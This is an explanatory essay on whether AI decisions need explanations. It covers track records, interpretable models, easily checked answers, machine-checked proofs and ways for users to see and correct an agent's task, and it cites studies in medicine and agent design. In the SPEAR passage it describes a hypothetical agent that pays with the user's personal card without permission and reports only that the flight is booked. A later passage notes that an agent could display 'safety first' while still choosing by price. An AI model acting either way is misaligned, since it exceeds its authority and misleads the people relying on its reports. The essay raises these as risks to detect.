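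Storm forecasting suits the reliability view for several reasons. The task is fixed, since everyone wants to know where the storm will be at a given time and how strong. The outcome is known within days and leaves little room for dispute. Forecasters also make many predictions for each storm, so they can soon tell skill from luck. And a forecast does not change the storm's path, whereas a medical prediction can change the treatment and therefore the outcome. Robbins also uses weather prediction as an example, arguing that an explanation might teach meteorologists something but that using an accurate forecast without one would not be wrong.

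A forecasting model's record has to include storms like the one being forecast. Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, so a record of only that season's earlier Atlantic storms would have contained no hurricanes. Anyone assessing how well the model handles strong storms has to include earlier seasons.

The supplier agent has few of these advantages. "Best" has no fixed meaning, a battery fault may take years to appear, and a bicycle maker might choose only 20 suppliers in that time. Even 20 choices without a mistake would be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that chooses badly one time in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of that record if the choices were independent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

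### What an average record leaves out

A system's average accuracy can hide a group of cases on which it does badly. Suppose a system is right in 98% of ordinary cases, which make up nine-tenths of its work, and in 68% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68, or 95%. A user with an unusual case who relies on the 95% figure will be far too confident. Robbins discusses a real program that outperformed dermatologists at detecting cancerous moles but did poorly on dark skin. Robbins rightly says that this is a failure of accuracy and that the program was not using skin colour as a reason. Testing each skin tone separately would reveal the failure, if somebody thought to do it.

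Robbins also shows why a good record can't justify a single decision. If the world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, a nurse who asks why will not accept the answer that the surgeon is the best in the world, because the nurse has seen something the record doesn't cover. A person working with an AI may not notice such a problem without some account of the case.

Reliability can also vary with conditions. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Buijsman describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. People usually discover such mistakes only through extensive testing or use. An explanation might reveal a weakness earlier, but only if it accurately reflects how the system works and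 somebody looks at it.

Tests also reflect their designer's idea of the task. Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care could have sent those patients home. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that hospitals should use it only for the question on which it was validated. That is a good rule, but the accuracy figure doesn't show that predicting who will die under usual care is a different question from who needs intensive care. Similarly, a hospital algorithm can predict costs accurately when the hospital wanted to find the sickest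 patients, and the supplier agent would score perfectly on a test of finding the lowest price.

Finally, an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time. People were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they usually kept their own answer when the two disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in a study of 181 professional recruiters, who did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Hospitals and companies therefore need to test the person and the system together. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better decisions in such a test, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that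 people can explain.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that are interpretable by design, such as a short list of rules or a score that a doctor can add up by hand, instead of pairing an opaque model with a doubtful explanation. An explanation produced afterwards only approximates the original model. If the two agreed in every case, the explanation could replace the model, and wherever they differ, the explanation misleads. When people can read the model itself, as they could with MYCIN's rules, they see exactly how it reaches a decision and don't have to trust a second program to explain it.

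London's objection depends on interpretable models being less accurate. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to interpret as the scoring systems doctors already used. Cinà and colleagues accept that simpler models sometimes perform worse, and would decide case by case whether the loss is worth it.

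The results are encouraging for tables of data whose columns each mean something to an expert. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) considers interpretable models a worthy aim but hard to build for text and images. Rudin's proposal could therefore work for many credit-scoring and hospital risk models, but it would be harder to apply to the supplier agent, which has to read websites and interpret a request written in ordinary language. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity matters in medicine because it can make it harder to ensure that a system works on new patients and that clinicians decide well with it. Interpretability doesn't guarantee either, so an interpretable model still has to be tested for both.

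## The view that answers should be easy to check

Even a well-tested system can be wrong in a particular case, so some researchers argue that people most need an easy way to check each answer. A buyer who can open Arden's dated quote and repeat the recall search doesn't have to know how the agent works or how its last 20 recommendations turned out.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of how much easy checking could help. An AI labels images and is right only 10% of the time, so nobody would use it based on its record. But suppose its explanations let people see immediately whether each label is right. Avery, who gets 80% right alone, accepts the correct labels and does the rest unaided, scoring 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Blake, who gets 50% right alone, scores 55%. Both do better than either they or the AI could alone, which is called complementary performance.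 Always deferring to whichever of the two, person or AI, has the better track record can't produce this result, because it only matches the accuracy of the better one.

### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the answer is correct. In one example, an AI has to say whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers yes, the person must solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. If it also highlights a path, the person can follow the line to the exit, which takes far less time than searching for one. Following the line can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because there may be another way out even if the highlighted path runs through a wall.

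Highlighting works well when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI marks the sentence that names Ulm, in a source the person trusts. It helps much less with a film review. In another of their examples, an AI calls a review positive and highlights the words about impressive special effects and an engaging theme. Those words are in the review and may have influenced the AI, but the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that.

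For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it less important that an explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning than that it helps a person verify the answer. For example, an AI might guess that a maze has a way out and find the path afterwards. The path would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer, but a person could use it to check the answer just as well. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations help developers debug a system and may help users learn its limits over time.

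An explanation can also expose a bad answer, for instance when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely. An AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds plausible, or right for a reason that looks wrong, and a person who rejects its answer still has to do the whole task.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. All five in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three people also achieved it with just the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but they already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as allowing verification. A stronger test would keep the task the same and vary how easy the explanation is to check.

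### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran experiments on over-reliance, which they treat as a choice. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, though not always consciously, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it.

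A simple sum shows what they have to weigh. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and each error that slips through costs 50 euros. A check that catches every error, in time to avoid the whole loss, saves on average

0.10 × €50 = €5

per answer, so it pays only if it costs less than 5 euros. If it catches 60% of errors, the limit falls to 3 euros. If the AI improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, even a perfect check is worth just 50 cents. Checking therefore has to become cheaper as AI becomes more reliable, or sensible people will stop doing it, unless the errors are very expensive. A 1% chance of a battery fault that costs 200,000 euros would justify spending up to 2,000 euros on a check.

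In the experiments, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually about 80%, roughly the same as that of people working alone. When it was wrong, any path it showed went through a wall. The five studies involved 731 people in total, and the second and third reused data from earlier studies.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
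|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the AI highlighted its path | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares) but not in smaller ones |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted path or written directions | Over-reliance was higher with written directions in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Nobody over-relied when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
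| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of explanation, to see how much pay people would give up for help | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path |

In the largest mazes, the highlighted path also made participants more accurate. The written directions ("left, left, up") described the same route, but people who received them over-relied on the AI about as much as people who received no explanation. The directions were complete but not legible enough to help, because using them took too much work.

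The fifth study measured how much participants valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

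This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but the conditions favoured checking. Online workers solved puzzles for small sums, a path is easier to check than an argument about a logic question, and the group in which nobody over-relied had only 15 members. Most importantly, every error was visible on the maze, whereas the supplier agent's report doesn't visibly show when the agent has skipped the recall database.

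### How much an explanation could add

An explanation can be easy to check yet contain nothing people need. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They compare real people with an imaginary perfect user who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each outcome and always makes the best choice. They calculate three quantities, illustrated here with invented figures for a set of hotel reviews, half of them fake.

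- **Theoretic value** is the most anyone could gain by using the evidence well. Someone who ignores the text and always answers "genuine" is right 50% of the time. If the perfect user, who reads the text, is right 90% of the time, the theoretic value is 90 − 50 = 40 points.
- **Human-complementary value** is the part of this gain that people's own judgments don't already supply. If the perfect user could reach 65% by looking only at people's unaided verdicts, then 90 − 65 = 25 points remain.
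- **Behavioural value** is the gain that people show in an experiment. If they are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 68% with it, the behavioural value is 8 points.

Explanations can help people because people don't work out everything that the evidence in front of them implies. A user who did would gain nothing from an explanation that a program derived from the same text and prediction, just as a perfect maze-solver would gain nothing from a highlighted path.

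Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar example reviews raised it by 8. But heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error for the real and random maps overlap. Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, perhaps closer attention to the text or more willingness to accept the AI's answers.

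In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most people can tell that by reading them, and the explanations added almost nothing to their own judgments. None of the four kinds of explanation, including explanations by experts, raised accuracy by more than 1 point, and one kind lowered it by 2 points on the beer reviews. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this by first testing people without explanations.

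They also reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to help. A general warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't show whether its current answer is right, but it may prompt people to use what they know. This is a fair objection to the word "only" in Fok and Weld's argument. It is a weaker objection to making answers easy to check, since a person who can confirm an answer in seconds has little need of such a warning.

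### Getting people to think before they agree

People may also accept an AI's answer without checking it, even when they can. One remedy is "evaluative AI", proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller. As Fok and Weld describe it, the AI presents evidence for and against several options instead of giving an answer, and leaves the person to decide. The buyer would name Arden, Bexley and Corran, and the agent would report that Arden had the lowest quote but had recalled a batch of packs, and that Corran had published no price.

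This suits decisions that depend on a comparison. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is closest. They expect that highlighting the route to the recommended exit would help little, since another exit might be closer, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would help a lot. Similarly, a quote from Arden confirms Arden's price but doesn't show that it is the lowest. But the person has to do more of the work.

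Evaluative AI is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested one such technique, which made people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing led participants to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

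In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) intervened only when people seemed likely to make a mistake. They gave science questions to laypeople and asked doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

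Srinivasan and Thomason then showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was low, and one arguing against it when their trust was high. This reduced over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Choosing explanations this way requires people to keep reporting their trust, because the researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour. The choice also depends on the person's trust, not on whether the AI is right in that case, so a doctor who rightly distrusts a diagnosis may see an argument in its favour.

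### Proofs that a machine can check

The clearest examples of easily checked answers come from mathematics. In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, the task is to work out whether a row of on-off switches can be set so that many conditions, each concerning three of the switches, all hold at once. Checking a proposed setting is easy, because it only requires going through the conditions. Fok and Weld compare checking a maze path with checking an answer to a problem of this type. Finding a setting that works is much harder, since *n* switches have 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps grows exponentially with *n* whatever method is used, and is at least 2^(cn) for some fixed number *c* above zero.

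In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved the hypothesis false by finding faster methods. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Nobody has to read all of that to accept the result. Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check that every step follows from the ones before it.

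Two days after the announcements, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Fortnow had not personally verified the proof. Readers of a Lean proof can check just a few things, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* illustrates. Claude proved the theorem in Lean in about eleven days, using only the language's three standard axioms and leaving no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. A reader can confirm which axioms were used and that no "sorry" remains without following the mathematics.

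Checking a proof is different from understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes working through a handwritten manuscript for many hours as a student, until every step seemed right. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow writes, "I had nothing." People can rely on a theorem without the intuition, but researchers who want to build on it usually can't. Two such researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

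Lean also cannot confirm that the theorem it checked is the one people care about. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's notes: "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Lean leaves a person to check only that the formal statement matches the paper, and Anthropic kept the file with that statement short so that a person could compare the two. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the slower time.

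### Which parts of ordinary work can people check?

Even in mathematics, somebody has to translate an argument into Lean before a machine can check it. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step that was very complicated to formalise, though it was so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of a written proof. AI is quickly making this translation easier. After Fortnow drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result that the post had listed as not having one.

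For other kinds of work, Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups agree on an answer. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos set out conditions under which one member can show the others that an answer is correct. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem within it. The other members must know enough to recognise a correct answer, even if they could not have found it. The member who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Maths puzzles can meet these conditions, but judgments of taste or value cannot.

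Choosing a supplier falls between the two. The buyer can compare a price with a dated quote, look up a safety certificate and redo the arithmetic, and links to the documents make this faster if the buyer opens them. A recall search is a one-sided check, much like the maze path. Arden's recall is strong evidence against Arden, but finding no recall doesn't prove that a battery is safe. No document can confirm that Arden will deliver on time next spring, and the buyer can't easily establish that no better supplier exists. The buyer also has to judge how much delay to accept for a lower price.

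Even where a check is possible, it depends on agreement about the task. Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The theorem is still correct, but a factory manager who asked an AI for a faster way to plan shifts and received this algorithm with a valid Lean proof would be no better off.

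The supplier agent can fail in the same way. If it takes "best" to mean cheapest, it can attach the quotes from Arden and Bexley, and the buyer can verify in seconds that Arden's is lower. The buyer could add a recall search to the checks only after realising that the agent had left safety out of its goal. People who rely on checking can therefore do without most of the agent's decision path, but they still need to see how it defined the task.

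## Can people see and correct the task an AI has set itself?

The task of a prediction model is defined by the quantity its developers trained it to predict. The task of a chatbot or an agent is defined partly by its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator (the company offering the product) gives the model before every conversation and that users rarely see. The agent then interprets each request, and if it plans before acting, the plan turns that interpretation into steps.

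The source of a mistaken goal matters because a correction has to reach it. If the operator's instructions tell the supplier agent to save money wherever possible, a buyer who corrects one request will have the same problem with the next. If the buyer adds the recall database to the plan, the agent may open the database and still rank the suppliers by price.

### A hospital program that predicted cost

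Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for extra help and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

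At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients were noticeably sicker than White patients. To estimate how many places Black patients had lost as a result, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

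The developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It did this well for both groups:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost the next year, at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

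But cost did not reliably reflect illness. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases.

An exact account of the program's inputs would not have exposed the fault. The program used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, and its developers had deliberately left out race. For a particular patient, a perfectly faithful explanation might have listed diabetes, two hospital stays and an expensive prescription, all sensible grounds for thinking the patient was ill. But it would not have shown that another patient, just as ill, got a lower score because spending on their care had been lower. A test of how accurately the program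 predicted cost would also have missed the fault.

The doctors who made many of the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well a system works across a population.

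Disclosing the goal would not have been enough, because many people could already see the task definition and thought it reasonable. Predicting cost was normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. To object, people also had to know that spending could differ between equally ill patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians may each have lacked some of the knowledge they needed to notice the problem. It also stresses that the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre.

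Once Obermeyer and colleagues had both the target and the health records, they could test a correction. They trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, and its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) described a method that compares possible targets using a sample of only 1,024 patients. These corrections are work for a developer or a hospital's data team, and a doctor looking at a risk score had no way to change what it measured.

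### Reading the operator's instructions

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an operator can show it to users. Bo, Kumar and colleagues tried this in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024) with 199 students on a university databases course. The students could use a tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment. Before opening it, some read its full system prompt and others read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, for example that it would give hints but no direct solutions. A third group read an unrelated text. Everyone answered one difficult question alone and could then revise the answer with the tutor's help.

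The tutor often explained this question badly. After using it, students scored an average of 0.10 marks lower out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Neither disclosure made a significant difference to the marks. But students who had read the full prompt became less overconfident than those who had read the unrelated text, and they were more likely to ask the tutor the question in their own words instead of pasting it in. Both disclosures raised expectations that the tutor then failed to meet. Ratings of its helpfulness fell after use by 1.28 points among students who had seen a disclosure and by 0.83 among the rest.

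These results are weak evidence against disclosure. The tutor had a suitable goal but got the database theory wrong, and describing its goal couldn't have fixed that. The students also couldn't edit the instructions. A better test would be to give the tutor a bad instruction, such as always agreeing with the student's first answer, and see which students noticed.

### Working out what a vague request means

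With an agent, most of the task definition comes from a request that somebody typed in a hurry. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how well language models work out what such a request means. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of choices made without seeing the full situation. Here the hidden part is what the user wants.) The test separates identifying a task from carrying it out:

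1. The researchers choose a fully specified task and hide it from the assistant. One example is to buy a particular toy excavator for children over three.
2. A second language model plays the user. It knows the hidden task but opens with a less specific request, at one of three levels of detail. The vaguest request for the excavator was "I need something to keep him busy".
3. The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns, and the simulated user reveals more as the conversation goes on.
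4. After each turn, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks, consisting of the true one and 14 similar ones. It does this in a separate conversation, so the list gives it no ideas for questions.
5. When the assistant stops asking and begins the task, it has committed. It has recovered the task if the true one is at the top of its ranking at that moment.

From the vaguest requests, fourteen models averaged 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. The best single result was 61%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. All fourteen scored between 81% and 88% on a shopping test with complete instructions, so a lack of shopping ability doesn't explain their low shopping scores. However, Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and developers have released newer models since. Current systems that reason before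 they reply may do considerably better.

Some models asked very little. GPT-5.4 committed after an average of one to two and a half turns, whatever the type of work. But asking more did not guarantee success. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine turns and still found the right product only 16% of the time.

To balance accuracy against the user's time, Dai and colleagues also gave each conversation a score:

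score = 1.5 × normalised rank − 0.02 × number of turns

normalised rank = 1 − (rank − 1) ÷ 14

Suppose one assistant commits on turn 2 with the true task in eighth place. Its normalised rank is 0.5, so it scores 0.75 − 0.04, or 0.71. Another commits on turn 10 with the true task in first place and scores 1.50 − 0.20, or 1.30. Moving the true task up one place adds about 0.11, slightly more than the penalty for five turns, so asking a question raises the score even if it improves the ranking only a little.

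However, the formula gives near misses a lot of credit. An assistant that commits on turn 2 with the true task in second place scores 1.35, compared with 1.30 for the slower assistant, even though the faster assistant is about to buy the wrong toy.

Fifty participants took the assistant's role, questioning the simulated user about one of five products, and 48% of them identified the right one. On the same products, the best model reached 37% and the median was about 25%. These conversations began with the most detailed of the three kinds of request, so the 48% is not directly comparable with the 22 to 32% for vague requests. On the combined score, people came last, averaging 0.64 against 0.70 to 1.10 for the models. Long conversations can't explain all of that, because fifteen turns lower the score by only 0.30. The formula implies that participants who missed the right product ranked it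 about eleventh or lower on average, perhaps because they took little care over the lower places. For a buyer who will receive only one product, the 48% matters more than the combined score.

With only 50 sessions, the lead over the best model could be due to chance, and results varied a lot by product. Half the models found the dog treats every time, and only one ever found the travel mug. In a more persuasive follow-up, Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to pick the product. The models' median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. They could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation, so their main weakness was asking the questions.

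The percentages also depend on how the simulated user behaves. Assistants did about equally well with real and simulated users (41% and 42%), but the real users were describing something they had already bought. Someone who hasn't decided what they want would be harder to simulate, and the buyer who asks for the "best" battery supplier may be in that position.

Training can help. After reinforcement learning on this score, Qwen3.5-9B identified the right product in 24% of conversations, up from 15%. The share of conversations in which it was wrong with relatively high confidence changed more, falling from 53% to 19%. Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful because the assistant can then tell the user that it is unsure.

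### Editing the plan

If the agent doesn't ask, the user can still inspect its plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that was already old. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, and three of the six plans had faults. About half the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps, while the others had to accept the plan as it was. Separately, half of all participants could check and change the agent's actions as it carried out the plan.

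The table covers the participants who had no say once the work began. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5.

| Task | Plan quality, original | Plan quality, after editing | Correct results, original plan | Correct results, edited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card repayment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
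| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing significantly improved results for currency exchange and significantly worsened them for the alarm. The other differences could be due to chance. Overall, though, editing lowered the quality of the plans, mostly because people made good ones worse.

Taking part in the planning also didn't make people better judges of the plans. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. By this measure, participants' trust was calibrated about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Of those who saw the faulty plans unedited, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task. Taking part was also more mentally demanding and frustrating.

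The currency plan shows how a faulty plan can look fine. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Most participants trusted the plan even though a tutorial had explained this rule. To find the fault, they had to think about how the agent would carry out the plan. The Japan plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could catch this only by checking its actions as it worked.

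A buyer spending a company's money might read a plan more carefully than someone earning a five-pence bonus for each good one. He and colleagues also stated the tasks in full, so their participants were looking for faulty steps, whereas the supplier agent had the wrong goal. The buyer could at least have seen that goal in a plan to visit three suppliers' websites, compare prices and choose the lowest, provided the agent wrote down the last step.

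### Showing an interpretation before acting

Some researchers propose that the agent state its interpretation of the task, so that the user doesn't have to infer it from a list of steps. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) applies the idea of common ground to agents. In its example, a user asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight from New York to Washington. Before booking, the agent asks whether a flight under $400 from LaGuardia, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would suit. The user replies that Kennedy airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent now has a figure for "affordable" and knows about a trade-off that the user might not have thought to mention.

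Long and Chilton also describe how a task definition can go wrong later. In one example, the company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card and reports only that it has booked the flight. It has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. In another, the agent saves the $100 rule and applies it to later trips, when a short journey to the airport may matter more. Long and Chilton would therefore let users inspect and edit saved preferences as well as the agent's current interpretation of the task. *SPEAR* is a position paper and reports no experiment.

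*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes in more detail what such a statement should contain. In its example, a person asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI uses bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text. If the person then asks for something "less childish", the AI may change the colours and leave all the text in place. The paper proposes that the system list the features it considers relevant, the value it has chosen for each, how the features depend on one another, and which matter most. The person could then add "amount of text" to the list, or suggest treating the poster as a museum display instead of a birthday invitation.

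The supplier agent's list might say that the price should be as low as possible, any delivery date is acceptable, and the supplier must publish a quote. The buyer would see that safety is missing and that the quote requirement rules out Corran. This is easier than noticing that a website is missing from a plan, although the buyer still has to notice an omission.

Subramonyam and colleagues do not assume that the displayed interpretation faithfully reflects the model's internal state. An agent could show "safety first", accept the buyer's changes and still choose by price. In practice, the user needs to know whether editing the list changes what the agent does. A developer can test this without looking inside the model by changing one entry at a time and comparing the agent's choices.

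### What a question is worth

Questions and previews take up the user's time, and wrong guesses cost money or work. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues compare them with a standard idea from decision theory, the value of information:

value of a question = expected result of the best choice after the answer − expected result of the best choice now

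Suppose the right supplier is worth €5,000 to the bicycle maker and the wrong one €3,000. The agent assigns a 60% probability to the buyer wanting the cheapest battery and 40% to the buyer putting safety first. If it acts on the likelier reading, the expected result is 0.6 × €5,000 + 0.4 × €3,000, or €4,200. If it asks, it can choose correctly and get €5,000. The question is therefore worth €800, far more than a minute of the buyer's time. A question about the colour of the casing is worth nothing if every answer leads to the same supplier. And if a wrong guess would cost only €10 and the agent is rightly 95% sure, asking is worth 50 cents, so the agent should probably proceed without asking.

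The calculation uses the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that is certain of its reading never asks, just as Fong's robot asked only when it was unsure. A preview doesn't depend on the agent having doubts, so it can expose a confident mistake if the buyer reads it carefully. This is a good reason to show the agent's interpretation even when it has no questions, at least for expensive or irreversible actions.

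Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask more valuable questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Given one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained one 78%. When neither could ask questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training improved the model's questions, not its guesses. But when the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it usually stopped too soon and recovered fewer details, like the models that committed early in the test by Dai and colleagues.

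The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people each described six photographs to an assistant so that it could recreate them. Participants could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained assistant, the final images matched the photographs better, and people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. They finished in about seven and a half minutes instead of nine, although they exchanged more words because both the questions and the answers were longer.

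This is encouraging evidence that clarification needn't be a burden. But the participants could see the photograph throughout, whereas the buyer may not know what matters until somebody asks. The study also compared two assistants that both asked questions, so it can't show whether asking works better than acting at once or showing a preview. Acting at once is often sensible for pictures because a wrong one can be replaced in seconds, but a wrong order for 5,000 battery packs can't be replaced that quickly.

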